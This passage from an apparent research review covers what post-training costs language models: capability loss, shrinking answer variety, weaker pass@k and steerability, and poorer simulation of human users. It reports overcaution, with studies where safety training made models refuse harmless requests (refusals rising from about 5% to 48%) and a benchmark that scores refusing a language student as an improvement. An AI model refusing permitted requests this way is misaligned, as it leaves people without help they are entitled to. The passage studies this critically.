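| 1 | 72.71 | 70.37 | 60.65 | 59.91 |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 70.03 | 57.92 | 60.04 |
| 2 | 65.50 | 69.31 | 54.74 | 60.01 |

Strength 0 is the model after SFT, and strength 1 is the same model with an added layer trained by DPO. Higher strengths exaggerate the difference between the two without further training. At strength 1, Qwen had lost 9.5 points in school maths, while Llama had gained 3.6. Llama's score fell below its starting point only at strength 2, and that loss is small enough to be chance on a test of this length. MMLU scores barely changed for either model, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have concluded that the training had almost no effect on either model's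 capability.

The paper also traces one loss to the model's failure to use earlier parts of the conversation. As the strength rose from 0 to 2, Qwen's score for its first reply rose from 7.43 to 8.51 out of 10, but its score for the second fell from 7.01 to 5.58. In one test, the model solved a puzzle about who parked which coloured car in which space. When the user then asked for the car colours in order from last to first, it listed popular car colours, starting with black. It answered correctly when the follow-up mentioned the passage above.

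The preference data contained only single exchanges, so it gave the model no practice in referring to earlier turns. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on multi-turn conversations for an extra epoch before the preference training, its second-reply score fell only from 7.20 to 7.06. Much of the apparent loss from alignment therefore came from the lack of multi-turn conversations in the dataset.

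### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its benchmark scores and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests it could answer, which researchers call over-refusal. They measure it by sending the model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting the refusals. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, includes questions such as how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench is larger, with about 80,000 prompts that a language model helped to write. Both also include harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

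Capability tests can miss large changes in a model's behaviour. Safety training lowered the average capability of Sun and colleagues' 7B model by less than a point, but it raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7%, averaged over three tests. On XSTest alone, refusals rose from 3% to 42%. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data brought the average down to 22.3%, but lowered the model's safety score by about three points. The model still refused harmless requests almost five times as often as it had before safety training.

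Xie and colleagues found something similar with SFT. The original s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless XSTest questions, but after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 it refused about half. R1-ACT teaches a model to consider whether a request is harmful before deciding whether to answer. The model refused about 19% of the harmless questions after training on the full R1-ACT dataset of 959 examples, and 56% after training on only ten of them, all harmful requests. Those ten examples were enough to teach it to refuse, but it also needed examples of harmless requests to learn when not to.

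Some safety tests make unnecessary refusals more of a problem by rewarding them. As an example of a harmful answer, Huang and colleagues show a model giving the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. They describe the question as malicious, but a language student might well ask it, and many people would want an assistant to answer. Their scoring counts refusing that student as an improvement.

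With the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to either comply or refuse. Its newer approach, called safe completions, penalises unsafe content in the model's answer and otherwise rewards helpfulness. The model may therefore give general information and leave out the dangerous details. This suits requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose, because the model can give an honest user some help without fully complying with a dishonest one.

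It also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. A model that gives a pharmacist general advice on drug safety when she asked for a specific dose hasn't refused, but it hasn't helped her much. Testers therefore have to grade the usefulness of answers as well as count refusals. Outright refusals still matter, and training for good character can make them slightly more common, as it did in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment. Their model still refused far less often than the small reasoning models did, but everyday conversations are a much easier test than questions designed to look dangerous.

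### From small models to frontier models

Most of the large losses come from models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues trained two sizes of the same reasoning model on DirectRefusal, which allows a rough comparison. The larger model lost less overall, but its losses were still serious. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the 7B model fell from 81.4% to 10.2% and the 32B model from 92.6% to 74.4%. On GSM8K, the 7B model lost 54 points and the 32B model lost 36. On GPQA, the larger model lost more, 25 points compared with 14, but the smaller model ended up at 25.8%, about what guessing would score, so it could hardly have fallen further.

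Much larger models lost less capability. GPT-4's exam average didn't change, and Jagadeesh and colleagues found no capability loss in the model they trained at OpenAI. When Sun and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. Size doesn't fully explain the smaller losses, because these developers also used more careful training than a thousand stock refusals. Small models are a good guide to which kinds of training do damage, such as imitating text in a style unlike the model's own or practising only single exchanges, but they don't reliably predict how many points a frontier model would lose.

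Canale's review found studies in which the alignment tax shrank or stayed flat as models got larger, and none in which it grew. Most of the comparisons involved only two to five sizes from one model family. Canale also proves that extrapolating from small models can be too optimistic when the effort of keeping a model safe is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. For example, if 99% of that effort in a small model grows with the square root of model size and the other 1% grows with size to the power of 1.5, the two parts would be about equal in a model a hundred times larger. Beyond that size, the faster-growing part would be the larger one. Nobody has shown that the alignment tax contains such a part, but if it does, experiments on small models would probably miss it.

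## Variety: do the answers become the same

A model can score as well as before on capability tests and still tell nearly the same bedtime story to everyone who asks for one. The tests don't detect this because they score each answer separately. Researchers measure variety by asking a model the same question many times and comparing the answers.

### Measuring variety

Suppose a model has answered the question about the neighbour's wallet sixteen times. The simplest check measures variety in wording by counting the different words and short phrases in the answers, adjusted for length. To compare meanings, researchers use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the average distance between pairs of embeddings measures semantic diversity. Researchers can also measure logical disagreement with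 a classifier that predicts whether one answer follows from another or contradicts it.

The Vendi score turns the distances between embeddings into an effective number of distinct answers. It is 1 if all sixteen answers are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. If eight answers make one point and the other eight make a completely different one, the score is 2. If the split is fifteen to one, the score is only 1.26, because a rare alternative adds little. If the four kinds of reply in the wallet example had nothing in common, narrowing would have cut the score from 3.6 to 1.3.

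These measures can move in opposite directions. Sixteen answers that all advise returning the wallet can vary a lot in wording but hardly at all in meaning. "Lower the voting age" and "don't lower the voting age" contradict each other, but they share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when variety disappears. It covers 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all descended from one base model with seven billion parameters. The three Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the three Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

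The researchers gave every model 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and contested questions, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. They deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
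|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Across all the tasks, the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models, while variety of wording held steady or rose. On story prompts, the Think line's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only the wording would therefore have shown a large gain in variety.

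The Think line probably lost variety early because its SFT examples came from so few sources. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated all 2.3 million of them, and a model that imitates two similar models ends up with roughly their range. The Instruct examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Instruct training started from the Think model after its SFT, and the broader examples restored about 40% of the variety that the Think examples had removed. The 38% in the table is the net loss after that recovery.

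This fits the idea that SFT narrows a model because of the examples it imitates, not because of imitation itself. But the two sets of examples also differed in whether they contained reasoning, and Karouzos and colleagues say only that the losses vary with the data. Broader examples didn't preserve the Instruct line's variety for long. DPO then reduced variety far more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, which had little left, and the two finished at about the same level.

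RL-Zero's 93% figure for variety is less impressive than it looks, partly because training had changed its models so little. They got between 50% and 61% of school maths problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. They also never went through the two training stages that do most to turn a base model into an assistant.

Another possible cause was the reasoning itself, since a long chain of thought might lead every attempt to the same answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by filling in an empty block of reasoning, which made the Think models answer at once. Variety did not recover after any of the three stages, apart from small increases on stories and on one test of following instructions. Training had already narrowed the answers. Switching off the reasoning also reduced accuracy, by 18% on school maths and 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming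 problems. The researchers conclude that no change at the time of use can fix the problem alone, which is a broad conclusion to draw from this one change.

The Think line lost the most semantic diversity on questions where people disagree, with a 78% drop on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. Even so, the Think model's answers to those prompts contradicted each other more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. The measurements can't show whether the Think model kept a range of opinions and expressed them in similar language, or was simply inconsistent.

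### Wrong answers removed and good ones lost

Some loss of variety is harmless. If a base model gives sixteen different totals for a restaurant bill and the trained model gives the right one every time, the drop in variety is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the drop twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones, where any remaining drop is real narrowing.

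| Task | Share of the drop that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval | under 10% |

Most of the variety lost on IFEval was among answers that had followed the instructions, whereas nearly all of the loss on HumanEval came from getting rid of broken programs.

Real narrowing makes repeated attempts less useful. Users commonly sample a model several times to gauge its uncertainty from the spread of answers, or to improve accuracy by majority voting, which here means asking sixteen times and taking the most frequent answer. On school maths, voting raised the base model's score by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, although the Think model had little room to improve. An algebra test gives a fairer comparison, because the Think model with its reasoning switched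 off and an RL-Zero model trained on maths both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score, because the most frequent answer was often the popular misconception.

Stories have no single correct answer, so quality and variety have to be judged separately. For story prompts, the effective number of distinct answers fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety and won about half the time. The base model is a weak opponent because it hasn't been trained to write what a user asks for, but a 97% win rate is still hard to dismiss. The judge compared only two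 stories at a time, so the win rate doesn't reflect how much the winning stories resembled each other. A parent who wants one story benefits greatly from the higher quality, but the lost variety is a problem for a magazine editor who receives hundreds of these stories.

### More good answers, and more repeats

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models trained on preferences offer more useful variety than base models. They gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. The prompts described the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what to compute. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched, so the comparison didn't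 need embeddings.

Their main measure, effective semantic diversity, counts only differences between answers that are good enough. In its simplest form, it is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. If a base model writes 32 programs and eight work, all of them different, it scores 25%. If a tuned model also writes 32 and 30 work, but only 12 of those are different, it scores 38%, even though more than half of its working programs are repeats.

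The real models followed this pattern. Models tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning scored higher than base models and SFT-only models. Among valid programs, the tuned models generally produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Shypula and colleagues also tried 100 story prompts, using a language model to grade quality and similarity. The tuned models' stories were more alike, but their score rose once quality was included.

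This agrees with the Olmo 3 results more closely than the headlines suggest. Both studies found that tuned models produce far more good answers, but that those answers repeat one another more. Which finding matters depends on who is asking. A programmer who generates 32 programs and discards the failures has more to choose from with the tuned model. If a thousand students each ask it once for an essay topic, nearly all will get a usable topic, but many will get the same one.

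### Different models, similar answers

Switching to another company's model may add little variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, with 50 answers per request. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

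It is hard to know how alarming a similarity of 0.8 is. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible replies to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary, which raises their score. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline by pairing answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for same-prompt pairs, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is still real, at two to three times the new baseline, but much smaller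 than the comparison with random pairs implied.

The metaphors for time are still uniform. Rivers appeared in 80% of the answers from 15 recent models and 90% of those from 43 of the models in the original study. However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study includes human answers to the same prompt, so they don't show whether people's answers would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set of answers from online workers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

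They also found that changing the prompt changes the answers. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of embeddings more than tripled. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Prompting can therefore bring out some of the variety that is rare by default, although rewording mostly shifted answers among ideas the models already used.

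Neither study compares assistants with their base models, so neither shows that post-training made the answers so similar. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same effect in languages generally, not only English, and how similar the answers were depended more on how well a model handled a language than on the language's own features.

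A single similarity score also misses much of how answers differ in meaning and form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026), eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it only 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Across all the pairs, the embedding score correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of meaning, and matching the answers sentence by sentence raised this to 0.61. The embedding score's correlation with ratings of form was not statistically significant.

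The researchers then compared 18 models on 25 measures. The models made similar points in different words. They differed most in how they opened and closed an answer, habits that each model repeated faithfully. Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026:

| Comparison | Measures that changed significantly | Direction of most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the same model | 22 of 25 | More alike on 17 |
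| Answers from different models | 21 of 25 | Further apart on 14 |

Embeddings alone would have been misleading about the second row. They showed different models moving 10% closer together, while the sentence-by-sentence comparison showed them moving 9.6% further apart.

One would expect this trend if each developer trained its model more firmly into its own persona, since the personas would become more consistent and easier to tell apart. But the models' sizes and designs changed over the same years, which could also explain the trend. Following Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through training gives better evidence. Many of their distinctive habits of format and phrasing became pronounced during SFT. The later stages then brought their answers closer in meaning, though each model kept its own mannerisms. The average distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164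 after reinforcement learning.

### Many attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning on maths and code rewards correct answers and has no interest in whether the model is charming. It therefore shows how much a model can narrow without anyone trying to give it a persona. Researchers usually measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

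pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts that rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%. The model would almost certainly fail on a single attempt either way, so the loss is only noticeable over many attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but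 lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Making the trained model's output more random recovered only a little of the loss.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of those problems. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but teaches it no new ones. Other post-training need not have this limit, since a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoner beat its base model at every number of attempts.

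Later work has made the result look less general. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine published models with stricter statistics. Only one showed both a lead with few attempts and a deficit with many, and it did so narrowly. It no longer qualified after a correction for testing nine models. Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparison. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit on 31% of its answers and a trained version on 12%, and the test counted every unfinished answer as wrong.

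Yang then used a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 10 and 60 attempts, while two with seven billion parameters showed no clear loss. The losses were concentrated in 2% to 3% of the problems the base model solved. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier. In another experiment with one small base model, all four reinforcement learning runs fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while SFT kept its lead throughout.

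Training for too long may account for much of the loss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on the same maths problems twenty times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, first-attempt accuracy on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries is already almost certain to solve it in 256, so more practice on that problem can add almost nothing to pass@256 and may crowd out other solutions. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some new problems, but as training continued, it lost the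 ability to solve more problems than it gained.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of timing, arguing that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it. Repeating a fixed set of problems twenty times may not count as prolonged training in this sense. The effect also depends on the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT raised first-attempt accuracy on school maths and lowered pass@32, but applying it directly to the pre-training checkpoint raised both.

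All this work measures whether a model can still find a correct answer, but not whether it can find more than one. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets a perfect pass@k score, and a count of different correct answers can rise just because the model is right more often. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring the chance that two correct answers differ. Its tasks have many valid solutions, such as colouring the points of a network under given rules, and a program identifies which solution the model has found.

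They trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with three reinforcement learning methods, and this chance fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22. This fits Sinha and colleagues' account of how small early leads grow during training.

The strongest current models give even less varied answers on these tasks. All seven that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, on problems with up to 355. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, coloured each of 128 networks eight times without a mistake, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per network. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different ones. It isn't clear how much of this came from reinforcement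 learning, because nobody outside the companies can test the corresponding base models.

The lack of variety doesn't matter to someone who needs only one valid colouring, but someone who dislikes the first and asks for another will probably get the same one. Asking a second model helps more, because different models had converged on different solutions, and mixing answers from two of them covered more solutions than either did alone.

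## Flexibility: can the model still take another role or view

A narrow default may do little harm if users who dislike the model's usual answer can ask for a different one. For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with meat to people who mention no diet, as long as it stops when a user says she is vegan. Dierking and colleagues give a similar example, and use the term "default collapse" when nearly all of a model's ordinary answers express one perspective. Such a model can still be fully steerable, where steerability is how faithfully it takes up another perspective when told to.

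The researchers use three kinds of prompt to measure the default and steerability separately. A neutral prompt contains only a question, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. A steering prompt adds a principle, such as preferring predictability, and an instruction to follow it even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. A recognition prompt includes the same description of the principle, but the model only has to identify which of the two answers expresses it. To pass either test on a question, the model must respond correctly both when the principle favours one answer and when it favours the other. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the prompt scores zero on both tests.

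### Training towards one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. It covers six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures.

| Dimension | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Everyone has an equal say | Leaders have a greater say |
| Individual and group | Duties to the group | Personal choice |
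| Uncertainty | Flexibility | Planning and clear rules |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Time | Past and present commitments | Future benefits |
| Enjoyment | Restraint | Indulgence |

Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the other questions, for testing.

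Under SFT, the default moved to the trained side almost at once, and steerability fell soon after. Llama passed the steering test on 88% of questions before training, 27% after 48 updates (about a tenth of the way through the first epoch), and 0.9% by the end. The models had learned to favour a value rather than just a list of answers, so the effect spread to topics that were absent from the training data. On questions about work and family, the finished models chose the trained side 99% of the time and passed the steering test about 1% of the time.

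The loss was slower and much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is entirely on the requested side. Llama's score when told to argue against its training fell from 6.28 to 4.89 after 1,314 updates, so its answers still leaned towards the requested side. In the multiple-choice steering test, the same checkpoint almost never picked the opposing option and passed on only 0.7% of questions.

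The DPO runs show most clearly that a developer can move the default without losing steerability. The default collapsed almost completely at every level of pressure, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. With RLHF, 52% of default answers were on the trained side at β = 5, and about 90% or more were at most settings from β = 50 upwards. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster at higher β. But in free-form answers, the models trained at low β were the least steerable, with a score of 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000. The low-β results are hard to interpret, partly because those models assigned little probability to either answer letter in the multiple-choice test.

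Disagreement among raters did little to preserve the minority view. When a quarter of the preference labels were reversed, the reward models still scored the majority view higher on most questions. At the highest pressure, the default reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split it reached 70%, still much more one-sided than the raters were.

### Can't or won't

A model may fail to take the other side because it can't tell which answer belongs to that side, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that the models mostly failed for the first reason. Llama's recognition score fell from 76% to 11% during SFT, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognised the other side's answer but did not give it.

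Even so, the model may not have forgotten what the other side thinks. Random guessing would pass the recognition test on about a quarter of questions, because each question requires two right answers. Llama's score of 11% suggests that it often gave its trained answer to the recognition questions too. A strong habit of choosing one option could cause both failures, and would also explain why the model could still argue for the other side in prose.

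The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, which covered both sides of each dimension. The table gives averages over the twelve runs, on questions not used in training.

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Passes recognition test | Passes steering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
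| After recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Both scores passed 90% after a few updates. Steerability recovered almost as well on work and family questions, which the recognition training had also left out. In free-form answers, the models followed instructions to favour either side slightly better than they had before any training. The default mostly stayed where SFT had put it, but it fell to 35% in the run trained towards short-term thinking.

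The models could therefore still take the other side, but this ability was hard to elicit with prompts. If SFT had erased what they knew about these values, briefly training them to match answers to descriptions would probably not have restored it on new topics. The recovery is weaker evidence about why steering failed, because recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and that similarity alone may explain why practice on one helped with the other. After this training, seven of the twelve models also put less than a fifth of their probability on the two answer letters, although steerability averaged 95% in the five that still put at least half there.

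In a second dataset, recognition and steering did not always rise and fall together. The researchers repeated the SFT experiment with 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagreed. Before training, Llama passed the steering test on 46% of the held-out questions but the recognition test on only 13%, so it could often follow a view it failed to identify. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%.

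All of these runs used data that favoured one side of one dimension, and mostly tested the models by multiple choice. Developers of real assistants train on a mixture of aims, so the experiments show how one-sided training can affect steerability, but not how much steerability released models have lost.

### Learning one person's views from examples

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the released base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering them with examples instead of instructions. Examples in a prompt can bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation. They can also provide information it couldn't have known, such as how one person answered the last five questions of a survey. To predict that person's sixth answer, the model has to let those five answers override what it would otherwise predict.

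On tasks that required adapting to a particular person or source, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary capability tests with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. An unsuitable prompt format is unlikely to explain the difference, since the results reported for the instruction-tuned models are from the best of three formats.

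The drops in accuracy were often small. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning. But its loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the person's actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, because the tuned version gave far less probability to answers other than its top guess. On seven sets of questions where the target was a whole distribution of answers, the instruction-tuned models matched that distribution less closely than their base models did in 20 of 21 comparisons.

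Spectrum Tuning is an alternative form of post-training that gives a base model a task description and a shuffled series of answers from one source, such as one person's survey responses, and trains it to predict each answer in turn. The resulting models were usually as steerable as their base models. They came closer to target distributions than the base models in ten of 21 comparisons and fell further from them in one. They also gave more varied answers. On requests with many valid answers, the Gemma version produced an average of 40.5 different valid ones in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

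These models can't yet replace assistants, because they generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard benchmarks and often ignored requirements such as a five-word limit. But one comparison gives further evidence that flexibility can be recovered after ordinary post-training. When Sorensen and colleagues applied their method to the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models, the average distance from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same distance as when they started from base models, and most of the lost steerability returned.

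### Predicting what people do

Predicting a person's behaviour is a demanding test of flexibility, because people make mistakes that an assistant's training discourages. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants decide whether compounds such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" are real words. They measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's responses.

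Post-trained models were worse than their base models at predicting people's answers in almost every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, both below the 0.2 that psychologists usually call a small effect. The loss grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the loss, because the models' most likely answers also matched people's less often, which wouldn't happen if post-training had only made the models surer of the same predictions.

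Telling the models each participant's age, nationality, education and so on made almost no difference. This was also true of the base models, so post-training did not cause it. Further training also doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from such experiments, predicted people's behaviour better on tasks it had not seen, with an average effect of 0.28.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and usually still did when both models received identical prompts. Prompts that asked the models to predict what a human would do, or gave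 them a selfish or emotional persona, did not close the gap.

The result reversed in one-round games, where aligned models predicted people's choices better about four times as often as base models did, and in choices between lotteries, where they did so about twice as often. Aligned models also predicted better in the first round of longer games. People's choices in one-round games are fairly close to what game theory recommends, but once players have a history, they retaliate and return favours, which base models predict better. The researchers conclude that alignment shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. These figures count how often each type of model predicted better and don't show by how much.

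The results also depend on how the model is asked. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. It took base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages. Among models with more than about ten billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions generally did better. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before instruction tuning and 27.6 after it, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally popular. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them on questions where people were divided.

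Stated percentages are enough to estimate how a town would vote on a bypass, but not to simulate a thousand residents arguing about it.

### Playing the customer, or the villain

Developers often test an assistant by having another model play its user. The second model has to be vague, impatient and occasionally wrong, which is nearly the opposite of what assistants learn in training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models stay in this role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. It also hardly ever ended a conversation at the right point, even though it had instructions for doing so.

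The researchers then trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play users. They trained the eight-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations. UserLM-8b stayed in role 94% of the time. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant, which suggests that assistant training had made the user's role harder to learn.

Naous and colleagues also report that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their results support only the weaker claim that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user. They compared a larger and a smaller model in both the Llama and GPT-4o families. In each pair, the larger model did better on three of six measures and worse on the other three. They also tested GPT-4o as the assistant on maths and coding tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.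 Some of that drop may be because UserLM-8b is a more realistic user, but it also added demands that weren't part of the task far more often than GPT-4o did.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models at playing airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks. On an index of similarity to the human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and almost never sent a short message. The customer-service agent succeeded 64% of the time with human customers and up to 78% with simulated ones.

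UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below most of the ordinary assistants, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents had low success rates with such specialised models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' weakness at following complex role-play instructions. A good simulated customer needs to follow a brief as well as behave unlike an assistant, and instruction tuning helps it follow the brief.

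Chat models also play villains less convincingly than good characters, which is a problem for novelists and game designers. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading chat models to play 800 characters, sorted into four moral levels. A language model scored each performance, starting from 5 and deducting points for departures from the character. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The models were particularly poor at portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with open aggression.

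Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible because it discourages the same traits. But they tested no base models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the possibility that scheming characters are harder to write than virtuous ones. GLM-4.6 had the highest score for villains, 2.96, which is above the average for egoists, so some assistants lose less than others.

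### Staying consistent in a role

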